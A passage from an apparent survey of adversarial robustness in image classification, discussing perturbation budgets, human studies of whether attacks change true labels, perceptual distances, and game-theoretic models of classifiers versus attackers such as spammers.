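| MNIST, in Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | 784 | 8.40 |
| CIFAR-10, in RobustBench | 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet at 224×224, in RobustBench | 4/255 | 150,528 | 6.09 |

The L2 budget of 0.5 and the L∞ budget of 8/255 each allow perturbations that the other excludes, so the two leaderboards measure robustness against different attackers. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 perturbation of 0.5 changes each value by only 2.3 steps of 1/255, while the L∞ budget allows 8. Concentrated on a few values, the same L2 perturbation can change one value by half the brightness range, or four values by a quarter of it, and the L∞ budget allows neither.

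RobustBench halves the budget per value for ImageNet's larger images, yet the permitted L2 distance is three and a half times that for CIFAR-10. Part of this increase is an artefact of resolution. If a 32×32 image is enlarged to 224×224 by turning each pixel into a 7×7 block, any change to it looks the same as before, but the change's L2 length is seven times as great, while its L∞ size stays the same. An L∞ budget therefore carries over between resolutions better than an L2 budget, at least as a measure of how the picture looks.

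Resolution matters more for the classifier. In the linear model used to explain the panda example, the attacker's effect on the weighted sum grows with the number of input values. A 224×224 image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image.

### The distance between classes

One could try to derive a budget ε from the data by requiring images of different classes to be at least 2ε apart, so that their norm balls don't overlap. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class.

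| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget considered | 0.1 | 0.031 |
| Smallest distance within the training set | 0.737 | 0.212 |
| Smallest distance from test to training images | 0.812 | 0.220 |

The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes is nearly seven times 8/255 apart, so the perturbation balls around them would start to overlap at a budget of 0.106, or about 27/255. DEEPSEC's budget of 0.1 is just below this limit, while 0.2 exceeds it. On MNIST the limit is about 0.37, so even Mądry's 0.3 is below it. In a subset of ImageNet, the paper found a few exceptions to this separation between classes, namely three pairs of duplicate images and two very noisy training examples.

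These distances refute the objection that the standard budgets make robustness impossible on these datasets, but they don't show that the budgets are safe. L∞ distance depends only on the value that differs most, and even two photographs of the same cat taken a moment apart can differ greatly at some pixel. We would therefore expect large distances between classes in almost any collection of photographs. An attacker also doesn't have to reach another photograph in the collection. Altering a few faint details may be enough to change what an image shows, even if the result doesn't resemble anything in the training set.

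The separation between classes also doesn't seem to be a good guide to choosing a training budget. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) derived a budget from this separation and tested whether training at that budget gave the best accuracy. The best training budget was about twice the derived one on a simple two-dimensional dataset and less than a fifth of it on CIFAR-10. The paper suggests that networks may have trouble learning to be robust at the large budgets derived from high-dimensional data.

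### Can people see it?

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested directly whether people can see the perturbations. They recruited 330 people online and showed each of them 50 photographs of birds, resized to 224×224. The set had ten birds in five versions each, one clean and the others attacked at 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps. Participants first saw one example altered by 8 steps and another altered by 1, each beside a clean picture. They then had to say whether each of the 50 photographs had been altered.

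| Budget | How often people spotted the change |
|---|---|
| 1/255 and 2/255 | Seldom; they almost always missed the smallest changes |
| 4/255 | More than half the time |
| 8/255 | Over 80% of the time |

Four of every five pictures were altered, so someone who always answered "altered" would have caught every change. The participants weren't doing that, since they missed nearly all the smallest changes. An ordinary user who isn't expecting an attack would presumably notice less than they did, because the participants knew what to look for and could compare five versions of each bird from memory.

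Even so, it is hard to call 8/255 imperceptible, let alone 16/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that changes of 8 steps may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks, and that smaller budgets deserve more attention. That follows if an attentive person must not notice the attack. Goodfellow wants ε to be as large as possible without changing the class, so visible noise is acceptable to him. If the noise must be hard to see, 8/255 is too large for images of this size, but if only the class must stay the same, it might be about right or even too small for many images, and too large for a few.

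### A different budget, a different winner

The choice of budget also affects which defences look best. Redgrave and Czajka propose a form of adversarial training that leaves the important parts of each training image unaltered, such as the bird in a photo of a bird. They used several methods to train networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, then attacked them all with AutoAttack. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

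| Budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Redgrave and Czajka's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 93.55 | 83.85 | 86.07 |
| 1/255 | 37.51 | 80.07 | 81.26 |
| 2/255 | 5.62 | 75.96 | 75.73 |
| 4/255 | 0.03 | 66.31 | 63.04 |
| 8/255 | 0.00 | 45.52 | 36.50 |

The new method is slightly ahead at 1/255 and nine points behind at 8/255, so a leaderboard at the smaller budget would reverse the order of the two defences. Redgrave and Czajka have an obvious interest in arguing that small budgets matter more, though their survey gives the argument some support. The undefended network has lost nearly all its accuracy at 4/255, so researchers don't need a budget of 8/255 to tell a defended model from an undefended one.

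They used the same 8/255 on the bird photographs, both for training and as the largest budget in their tests. With ordinary training, one network classified 73.7% of clean pictures correctly. With adversarial training at 8/255, it classified only 34.6% of clean pictures correctly, and only 4.6% of those attacked at that budget. None of the defences they tried on birds, with either of two network designs, reached 8% accuracy under attack. People had settled on 8/255 for tiny pictures in ten classes, such as trucks and frogs. Telling 200 bird species apart is much harder and often depends on fine markings.

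## When a permitted change alters the true label

Standard scoring of a classifier assumes that no change within the budget alters the true label. Suppose an attacker redraws a handwritten 3 as a 5 within the norm ball. The evaluation still uses "3" as the correct answer, so it counts a classifier that predicts "5" as fooled and one that predicts "3" as robust. Error-region risk would score both correctly, but it requires a true label for the altered image.

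### Too sensitive or too invariant

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways a classifier f can fail near an image x that it classifies correctly. The same five researchers refined the definitions in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). Let O be the labelling oracle and x* an altered image within distance ε of x.

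| Kind of adversarial example | Classifier's answer | True label |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-based | Changes: f(x*) ≠ f(x) | Stays the same: O(x*) = O(x) |
| Invariance-based | Stays the same: f(x*) = f(x) | Changes to another class: O(x*) ≠ O(x) |

The panda that GoogLeNet classified as a gibbon is a sensitivity-based example. An invariance-based example must show a recognisable member of another class, so scribbling over a digit until nobody can read it doesn't count. The example must also stay within the distance limit. Otherwise, an attacker who starts from an 8 could submit any unaltered digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8.

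A classifier that labels every image "cat" has no sensitivity-based examples, but any picture of a dog that a permitted change can produce from a picture of a cat is an invariance-based one. Jacobsen and colleagues also describe a more plausible case, a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5. Most small changes disappear in this step, which makes the classifier very robust in L∞. But an attacker can turn a 1 into a 4 for human viewers by adding strokes just below 0.5. Rounding removes these strokes, so the classifier gives the same label as before.

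One flaw can make a classifier change its answer when the true label stays the same, and keep its answer when the true label changes. Jacobsen and colleagues studied a classifier on the two spheres that Gilmer, Metz and colleagues had used, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier measures a point's length but ignores 10 of its 500 coordinates, and it is almost perfect on ordinary test points. An attacker can slide a point along the outer sphere, moving its length into the ignored coordinates, until the classifier wrongly places it on the inner sphere. An attacker can also take a point on the inner sphere and lengthen it in the ignored coordinates alone. A typical point needs a move of about 0.7 to reach the outer sphere, and the classifier's answer never changes. Someone who tested only for changed answers would find no errors around the inner sphere.

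### Why no single budget works

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance d aligned with the labelling oracle if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class:

$$d(x,x_1)<d(x,x_2)\quad\text{whenever}\quad O(x_1)=O(x)\ne O(x_2)$$

Pixel norms are not aligned in this sense. In Goodfellow's example, a 7 and a 9 from MNIST are 3.21 apart in L2, but a noisy copy of a digit can be further than that from the original. The same 7 and 9 are 0.996 apart in L∞, which is almost the maximum, so L∞ is a better norm for copying labels from one image to its neighbours, though the experiments below show that it is still misaligned.

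Now let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns x into a member of another class. If the norm is misaligned at x, some harmless change is larger than ε*(x), and every budget causes a problem:

- With a budget below ε*(x), the ball leaves out the harmless change. A classifier can be perfectly robust within the ball and still misclassify the harmlessly altered image.
- With a budget of ε*(x) or more, the ball includes an image of another class. A classifier that gives the same answer throughout the ball gets that image wrong.

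In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by 19 in L2 distance. Adding random noise that people can hardly see changes it by the same amount. Any L2 budget that permits the noise therefore also permits the pineapple, which changes the true label.

The argument is stronger against large budgets than against small ones. A classifier may still handle the noise correctly under a small budget, but under a large one, no classifier can both keep its original answer and label the pineapple correctly. A perfect classifier would get both cases right, yet at the larger budget it would score worse than one that ignored the pineapple.

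Giving each image its own budget would help, since ε*(x) varies from image to image. That would keep the pineapple out of the ball, but the noise would still be outside it.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With an aligned distance for handwritten digits, one could store a labelled example of each digit, measure the distance from a new image to all ten examples, and copy the label of the nearest. By the definition of alignment, the nearest example is always from the image's own class, so this program never makes a mistake. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise, and this distance is aligned.

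Alignment, though, requires every picture of a cat to be closer to every other picture of a cat than to any picture of a dog. The standard rules require only a region around each image where the class stays the same, and a small enough ball usually provides one. The lemma therefore does not rule out imperfect distances that work well near real images.

### Redrawing digits within the budget

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, which they considered the only image dataset on which models could withstand large perturbations. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched the training set for a nearby digit of a different class, allowing for small rotations, shifts, slants and changes of size. It then changed the test image's pixels to match that digit as closely as the budget allowed. The program did not use any of the classifiers under test. One of the researchers also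 altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| L∞ budget | Label changed, automated | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

All the evaluators gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two. An automated attack that limited the number of changed pixels succeeded on 55% of digits. When it succeeded, it changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

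These rates are minimums, because a better program or a more patient editor might have succeeded more often. They also confirm that the smallest distance between classes, 0.737 for the MNIST training digits, is a poor guide to a safe budget, since an attacker can alter what people see with a change less than half that size.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images for that budget, its predictions matched the original test labels 96% of the time but matched human labels only 63% of the time (their introduction gives 60%). On the hand-made images, they matched human labels 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing among ten digits.

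Both figures follow almost directly from the human labels, since 63 is 100 minus 37 and 12 is 100 minus 88. A model that gives the same answer everywhere in the ball must disagree with people whenever they label the altered image differently. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees that the model keeps the original label. Measured against the true labels of the altered images, the model's robust accuracy on the 50 hand-edited digits is at most 12%.

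On the images whose label had changed at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network's labels matched people's 33% of the time, while those of Mądry and colleagues' network, trained for that budget, never did. There were few such images, but the pattern held when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks at budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often a network's labels for the altered digits matched people's. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. Choosing a small budget therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. However, errors on digits altered by more than a network's training budget don't contradict its designers' claims.

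Over-robust networks can still score well on ordinary test data. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to how clean the dataset is, with features that have little to do with a digit's identity still predicting it. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well, and small changes to the image hardly affect it. In their simplified model, one feature, equal to +0.5 or −0.5, determines the true label. A second feature, equal to +1 or −1, matches the label in nearly all the collected data. A classifier that uses only the second feature is almost always right on test data, and its output stays the same under any change smaller than 1, but a change of just over 0.5 is enough to alter the true label.

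Training on rotated and shifted digits makes such shortcuts less useful. This training brought the networks' answers closer to people's, but the networks trained at large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

### Label changes on CIFAR-10

MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are about ten times the usual 8/255 for colour photographs, so the same problem might not arise with photographs. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested an intermediate L∞ budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the value Carlini later criticised in DEEPSEC. They split 99 people into three groups, which labelled different versions of the same 100 images.

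| Version of the images | Average accuracy of people |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91% |
| Attacked, while keeping the image similar to the original | 79% |
| Attacked, while making the image less similar to the original | 36% |

These results support Carlini's objection that people struggle with such images. They also show that, at the same budget, people misread far more of the attacked images when the attack was designed to confuse people as well as the network.

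The main evidence at 8/255 comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, whose best model reached 73.71% robust accuracy. They asked three people and GPT-4 to label the 2,629 attacked test images that this model got wrong. The people also labelled the clean versions and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high.

The three people were right about 64% of the attacked images on average, and GPT-4 was right about 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues then assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the model had got right. Under that assumption, people's accuracy on the whole test set is 90.46%, close to the ceiling that the scaling laws predict for models.

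To estimate how many images had lost their original class, the researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the model, and the researchers describe the images as clear pictures of the wrong class. The rest were mostly too ambiguous to label. Excluding all 727 raises robust accuracy to 79.49% for the model and an estimated 96.46% for people.

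The study is small, and all three participants belonged to the research team. Some of the images were also hard to label even before they were attacked. Participants' accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, which means they mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean ones. The match with the scaling laws may also be partly luck. The formula behind Bartoldson and colleagues' headline prediction gives a ceiling of about 90%, but their alternative formula, converted in the same way, gives about 87%.

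Forced choices make such studies harder to interpret, because people sometimes guess correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues used the confidence ratings to deal with this. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with a "Cannot tell" button, which separates images people recognise from those they guess.

Neither the 7.3% nor the 90.46% measures how well people would withstand an attack aimed at them. AutoAttack searched for images that this model would get wrong, and some of them happened to confuse people. A search for images that change people's answers would probably find more, as with the images in Sharif and colleagues' study. Attacking a different model would also produce different images, so a benchmark that removes invalid images would need new human labels for each model.

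The problem may also grow as defences improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. An attacker can defeat an ordinary network with faint noise that means nothing to a person, but may have to change what a picture shows to defeat a robust one.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports a similar effect while defending a method that Fort helped design. Other researchers had reduced the method's accuracy to near zero, but a bug in their code let each round of the attack add another 8/255, so the change could reach 160/255 after 20 rounds. With the limit enforced, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. Some of the attacks that still succeeded also seemed to change what people saw. A lecture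 audience, given a short list of classes, mostly called an attacked house a road and an attacked sea a mountain. With only two selected images and no recorded vote, this adds little to the estimate of how often labels change at 8/255.

### Harmless changes outside the ball

A slight rotation or shift can take an image far outside any usable norm ball. Sharif and colleagues measured two rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, at least one by 0.87 or more, and the L2 distance from the original was at least 15.83.

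Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed an attacker to rotate each image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its width and height. They tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on every image and counted the image as misclassified if any of them fooled the classifier. Accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10, from 99% to 26% on MNIST, and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. The attack uses only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. Training against pixel changes did not make networks robust to rotations and shifts, and combining the two kinds of change reduced accuracy more than either alone.

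This attacker also has a budget, but it is easier to justify. The attacker can adjust three numbers instead of thousands, so an evaluator can search the possible changes almost exhaustively, and few photographs change class when tilted by 30 degrees. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, training on the worst of ten random transformations and taking a majority vote over several versions of each image raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet to 56%.

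Other harmless changes are harder to describe with a few numbers. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a test in which visible geometric patterns covered pictures from ten ImageNet classes. Six people stayed above 93% accuracy at every difficulty level, while most of the models often did much worse, even at the easy level.

An evaluator could allow combinations of changes, such as small rotations together with small L∞ perturbations. Sharif and colleagues warn that this doesn't fix the flaws of the individual measures. If an L∞ budget already includes images of the wrong class, also allowing rotations doesn't remove them. Requiring an image to satisfy two norms at once removes some of these images, but it excludes even more of the harmless changes.

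### Distances that imitate human judgement

Some measures of similarity are designed to follow human vision more closely. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares patterns of brightness and contrast, and gives identical images a score of 1. Sharif and colleagues found that it can give a low score to two images of the same thing and a high score to images of different people. A photograph of a horse and a slightly rotated and shifted copy scored only 0.36. A portrait scored 0.95 against a version with another actor's face, but only 0.87 against a copy with some random noise.

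Learned distances use a neural network instead. LPIPS, a common one, feeds both images into a network trained on photographs and compares its internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. If φ(x) is the list of suitably scaled activations for image x, the distance is

$$d(x,x')=\lVert\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\rVert_2$$

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaces the norm ball with the set of images within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original, and trains models against attacks inside that set. The paper concludes that this set closely approximates all the imperceptible changes that fool a model, and that the training also protects against kinds of attack not used in training. That would be an improvement on a norm ball, but the set still leaves out visible changes that preserve the content, such as a thick border around a pirated video of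 a boxing match.

The main objection is that attackers can fool φ too, since it is a neural network. Goodfellow and colleagues made a similar point in 2014, when they noted that vision researchers often used distance between network features as a stand-in for perceived distance. An attacker could look for an image that people can't distinguish from the original but that LPIPS places far away, outside the set the defence covers. They could also look for an image that LPIPS places nearby but that people see as something else, which would make the copied label wrong. Defenders can train against attacks inside the LPIPS set, but that doesn't correct the set's boundary.

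A more robust network might give a better distance, but withstanding small perturbations doesn't make a network classify images as people do. Tramèr and colleagues mention earlier work in which it was hard to find images of different classes with nearly the same logits in a robust network. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two robust ImageNet models assigned different labels. For example, one model classified a picture as a lion and the other classified it as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

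Each of the four models used to make the pictures agreed with people about half the time. The average had to be close to 50%, because exactly one of the two models agreed with each human answer, but the experiment also showed that none of the four was notably closer to people than the others. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. On pictures like these, a distance built from such a network could easily put the boundary between two classes where people would not.

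## Who moves first in games between classifier and attacker

Whether the attacker chooses an attack before or after seeing the classifier can decide the result by itself, but a threat model can leave this out even if it lists every permitted change and defines an error precisely.

Suppose an email service has time to run only one of two filters on each message. One filter reads plain text, and the other reads text inside pictures. A spammer can send an advertisement in either form. In the table, 1 means the advertisement gets through and 0 means the filter catches it.

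| | Text filter | Picture filter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement in plain text | 0 | 1 |
| Advertisement inside a picture | 1 | 0 |

If the service commits to a filter that the spammer can see, the spammer uses the format that filter misses, and the error is 1. If the spammer has to commit first, the service picks the filter that catches the spammer's format, and the error is 0. If the service chooses between the two filters with a fair coin toss for each message and hides the result, either format gets through half the time, so the error is 1/2.

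Let E(f, a) be the error of filter f under attack a. Without the coin, the two orders give

$$\min_f\max_a E(f,a)=1\qquad\qquad \max_a\min_f E(f,a)=0$$

The expression on the left is the minimax value, the lowest error the defender can guarantee when the attacker replies to the defender's choice. In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a choice, and the other (the follower) sees it before replying. If the game is zero-sum, so that one side gains exactly what the other loses, the leader's best choice is the minimax one.

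A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing only their own. The filter game has no equilibrium in fixed choices (pure strategies), because in every cell of the table one player would want to switch. It does have one in randomised (mixed) strategies. If both players toss fair coins, the error is 1/2, and neither can change it by switching strategy alone. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any zero-sum game with finitely many choices, mixing removes the advantage of moving second. The second player may know the probabilities but must not see the draw, because a spammer who learns how the filter's coin landed before sending the message can raise the error back to 1.

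Under the standard rules, the defender moves first, because the attacker receives the trained classifier. The winning defence in the NIPS 2017 contest had an average accuracy of 95.3%, but an attacker who could have seen it and picked the most damaging submitted attack would have cut that to 11.8%.

### Spammers who count the cost

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gives each side its own payoffs. The filter's owner gains from classifying messages correctly and loses from mistakes and from each feature measured. The spammer gains when spam gets through but loses something for each feature changed, so they alter a message only if the gain from getting it through exceeds the loss from the changes.

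The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up a score for each feature according to how much more often it occurs in spam than in ordinary mail. Suppose a message scores 3 points above the threshold. Adding "meeting" lowers the score by 1.2 and adding "seminar" lowers it by 1, and each costs the spammer $1. Misspelling the product's name lowers it by 2 but costs $3 in lost sales. The cheapest disguise is the misspelling plus either word, for $4. A spammer who expects to gain $5 will use it, while one who expects $2 will leave the message unchanged and let the filter block it. With many features this search is NP-hard, but Dalvi and colleagues give a method that approximates the answer to any desired accuracy.

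The filter's designer can work out the same disguises and estimate how likely it is that a harmless-looking message began as spam. In spam experiments by Dalvi and colleagues, a filter that used this estimate greatly outperformed an ordinary one. Here, though, the filter moves last. The spammer's plan is a best reply to the old filter, and the spammer is assumed to think that the filter does not account for attackers. The result therefore describes a new filter before spammers have adapted to it.

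They did not solve for an equilibrium, partly because the number of possible filters grows so quickly with the number of features. Five yes-or-no features already allow 32 possible messages and over four billion filters. They proved that an equilibrium exists if every change either costs one unit or is impossible, but finding it requires the exact probability of every message. An equilibrium strategy also assumes an opponent who plays perfectly, which they considered highly unrealistic.

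In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) treated the email provider as the leader, the player who moves first. The provider deploys a filter, and spammers write new messages with that filter in mind. To choose the best filter, the provider has to predict the spammers' best reply to each candidate and pick the one that performs best against that reply. This is a bilevel problem because the spammers' optimisation is nested inside the provider's.

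Several replies may be equally good for the follower but differ in how much they hurt the leader. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) assumes that the follower picks the one that hurts the leader most. It is already pessimistic to assume that the spammer knows the whole filter, since email providers do not publish full descriptions of their defences.

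In Mądry and colleagues' formulation, adversarial training has the same order of moves as Brückner and Scheffer's game, but it is zero-sum and does not penalize the attacker for changes within the norm ball.

### When a hidden coin toss helps

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that contains the game of the two filters. Half of all inputs belong to class −1 and lie at 0 on a number line. The other half belong to class +1 and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker may move any point by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers, one that outputs +1 only for points left of −1/2 and one that outputs +1 only for points right of 1/2.

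The attacker can fool both classifiers on class +1 by moving its points to 0, so the adversarial risk is at least 1/2. For class −1, moving a point left fools only one classifier and moving it right fools only the other, so these points add half of the filter game's error to the risk. The total risk is 1 if the defender commits first, 1/2 if the attacker commits first, and 3/4 if the defender chooses a classifier by a coin toss that the attacker can't see.

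The coin helps here partly because the defender has only these two classifiers. A classifier that labelled every point +1 would have a risk of 1/2 under any attack, although it would also mislabel half of the unaltered points.

Meunier and colleagues extended von Neumann's theorem to image classification, where both sides have infinitely many choices, provided the loss is bounded and meets a continuity condition. Under these conditions, the lowest risk that a randomising defender can guarantee against an attacker who sees the probabilities equals the highest risk that an attacker can guarantee without seeing them. Strategies arbitrarily close to an equilibrium therefore always exist. Randomising doesn't always help, because a single fixed classifier is already optimal when the classes are far enough apart.

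Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied a slightly different attacker, who incurs a small penalty for each point moved or for the distance moved. This attacker moves only points close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. Those points come from a strip beside the boundary, and the defender's best reply is to relabel that strip. Relabeling creates a new boundary with other points near it, so the old attack is no longer the best one. Pinot and colleagues proved that this game has no equilibrium in pure strategies and that, for any fixed classifier, a suitable mixture of it and the best reply to its optimal attack has a lower worst-case risk than the classifier alone.

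They turned this into a defence with two networks. They trained the first adversarially and the second on adversarial examples made against the first, then answered each input with the first network 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the mixture classified 55% of images correctly under an attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for an adversarially trained network alone.

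That 55% looks too high. An attacker could ignore the second network and attack only the first. If the first network also gets 42% right under attack, then even a second network that never made a mistake would bring the mixture to only

$$0.8\times 42\%+0.2\times 100\%=53.6\%$$

The adapted attack therefore seems to have been weaker than simply attacking the first network.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, explained how this could happen. The adapted attack followed the gradient of the average loss, which can point towards a change that fools neither classifier. Suppose an input has two numbers, and one classifier errs if the first rises by more than 1, while the other errs if the second does. With an L2 budget of 1.2, an attacker can fool one classifier by raising one number by 1.2, but an attack that follows the average raises both by 0.85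 and fools neither.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack goes through the networks one at a time and keeps each new change unless it makes the mixture more accurate. Under this attack, the mixtures trained by Pinot and colleagues' method were less robust than a single adversarially trained network. The theorem that randomising can help still holds, but these mixtures were not examples of it. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) later derived necessary and sufficient conditions for such mixtures to be useful. Meunier and colleagues' mixtures gained only a little over one percentage point on CIFAR-10, and training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

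### Training that goes round in circles

A leader in a Stackelberg game considers how the attacker would respond to every possible classifier. Adversarial training simplifies this by alternating between attacking the current classifier and adjusting it. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies an idealised version in which each side makes the best possible reply to the other's last move. The classifier is linear, the attacker may change each feature by at most ε, and the game is zero-sum.

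A feature is called non-robust here if its average differs from zero by no more than ε. Suppose a feature averages +0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other, and ε is 0.02. If the classifier gives this feature a positive weight, the attacker subtracts 0.02 from it in the first class, which moves that class's average to −0.01. The retrained classifier then gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker now adds 0.02 to the original feature in the first class instead, which makes the average +0.03, and the next classifier goes back to a positive weight, so the weight keeps changing sign.

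Balcan and colleagues ran an experiment with about 2,000 weak features and one robust feature that matched the label 70% of the time. Alternating training produced a classifier with 100% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. They then trained another classifier by putting the formula for the attacker's best reply directly into the objective, so that the classifier truly moved first. This classifier ignored nearly all of the weak features, and its clean and robust accuracy were both 70%.

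This game does have an equilibrium in pure strategies, in which the classifier is unique and gives the non-robust features no weight. The attacker shifts each of those features just far enough to make its average zero, which in the example uses only half the budget. The classifier ignores these features, so shifting them gains the attacker nothing, but if the attacker stopped, the classifier would start using them again. If each change carried even a small penalty, the attacker would stop. This explains why Balcan and colleagues find an equilibrium, while Pinot and colleagues, who do penalize the attacker for changes, find none.

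In practice, adversarial training seldom lets either side finish optimising. When Balcan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the two methods were similarly robust if the classifier took only one gradient step per round. With more steps, the alternating method was less robust than the other, by up to about 20 points at three steps. The cycle is therefore a weakness of the procedure, but it doesn't show that ordinary adversarially trained networks cycle too.

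Another problem is the payoff. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the attacker in adversarial training maximises a smooth loss, because gradient methods cannot work with a count of errors. A large loss doesn't guarantee an error. Suppose that with ten classes, one change to the input leaves the correct class at 11%, one wrong class at 9% and the others at 10%. The answer is still right, though the loss is 2.21. Another change gives the correct class 49% and a single wrong class 51%, which makes the answer wrong with a loss of only 0.71. An attacker who maximises the loss chooses the first change, even though only the second causes an error.

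Their remedy is to give the players different objectives. For each wrong class, the attacker looks for the change that raises that class's score furthest above the correct class's score, then uses the best of these changes. If the best one still leaves the correct class ahead, no adversarial example exists in the ball. The defender still minimises the usual loss, which is sound for the defender because that loss is an upper bound on the error. The game is non-zero-sum only in the technical sense that the players optimise different functions, whereas the spammer and email provider in Dalvi and colleagues' game want different things.

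Training with separate objectives mostly makes robustness more stable. Under one 40-step attack, the accuracy of an ordinary adversarially trained network fell from 45.9% at its best point in training to 39.5% at the end, while the network trained with separate objectives fell only from 45.2% to 45.0%. The two are about equally robust at their best points, so a designer who stops training at the right moment gains little from the separate objectives. The new attack also came within 0.2 points of AutoAttack on nine leading defences, with fewer steps and no restarts.

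### Detectors that moved second

A proactive defence anticipates attacks, while a reactive one responds to attacks the defender has already seen. The distinction comes from Biggio, Fumera and Roli, and Gilmer and colleagues use it to explain a dispute about detecting adversarial images.

Any attack that doesn't depend on the defender's model produces images from a fixed distribution, so the defender can collect samples and train a program to recognise them. Several early papers did this and reported that simple statistics could separate adversarial images from clean ones. This is like letting the spammer commit first in the filter game and then choosing the matching filter.

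Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner later broke many of these detectors with attacks that took the detectors into account. The detectors had worked as reactive defences against particular attacks but failed as proactive ones. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that clearer rules in each paper might have prevented the cycle of claims and refutations. A paper could reasonably have claimed that its detector catches the images a given attack program produces, which is useful if many attackers download that program and use it unmodified.

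### Playing again and again

In spam filtering, both sides can move repeatedly. In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton describe a cycle in which a classifier works well at first, then gets worse as attackers change their methods, and then its owner updates it. Dalvi and colleagues write that methods for tracking gradual change in data are not enough, because here the data change in response to the classifier.

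How often attacks succeed in such a game depends partly on how quickly each side responds. Suppose that in the filter game, spammers need two days to notice a new filter and switch formats, and the service then needs five days to replace the filter. Advertisements get through on five of every seven days, or 71% of the time. If the service can replace the filter in one day, they get through on one day in three. The filters are no more robust in the second case, and testing any of them against an attacker who can see it would still give an error of 1.

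Repeated play also lets the attacker learn from failure. If the service secretly picks one filter and keeps it, a spammer whose first message fails knows that the other format will work, and can use it until the service changes the filter. With this kind of attacker in mind, Goodfellow proposed dynamic models, which change each time they run, in 2019 as a research direction rather than a finished defence. If the service tosses a coin for every message, an earlier success doesn't guarantee the next one. A spammer who sends 1,000 copies then gets about 500 through instead of all 1,000, though this does little to stop someone who needs only one success.

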